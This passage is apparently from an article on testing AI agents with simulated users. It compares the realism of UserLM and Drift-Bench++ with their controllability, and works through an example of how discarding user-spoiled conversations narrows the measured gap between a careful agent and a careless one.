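Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up control in pursuit of realism. For their tests with an assistant, Naous and colleagues made UserLM easier to control but less realistic. It had learned when people end conversations, but they disabled this ability. They also discarded messages of more than 25 words, because these tended to reveal the whole task, and messages of fewer than three. These rules kept the conversations usable, but they also prevented the simulated user from answering with a one-word "yes" or leaving before the agent had finished. People do both often enough to matter in a test.

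A compromise is to have a program determine when an error occurs and a model put it into words, as Drift-Bench++ does for faulty requests. The task can still be scored because the program has a record of what the customer really wants. But the program can produce only the errors that its designers thought of.

The alternative is to let the simulator behave freely and afterwards discard conversations that the user has spoiled. This can hide differences between agents that the test should reveal. Suppose Dana gives the wrong order number in 10 of 100 conversations. A careful agent still succeeds in 8 of those 10 and a careless one in 3, and both succeed in 81 of the other 90. Their success rates are 89% and 84%. If reviewers discard the failures among those 10 as Dana's fault, the rates become 89 out of 98 and 84 out of 93, or 90.8% and 90.3%, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 5 percentage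 points to about 0.5.

It would be fairer to restart each spoiled conversation from the point of the error with a reference agent known to be careful. If that agent can still complete the task, the failure counts against the agent under test. This works only if the simulated user has fixed facts to consult, such as the two emails in Dana's inbox. A simulator like UserLM, which is given only a broad goal, would have to make up the correct number as well as the wrong one.
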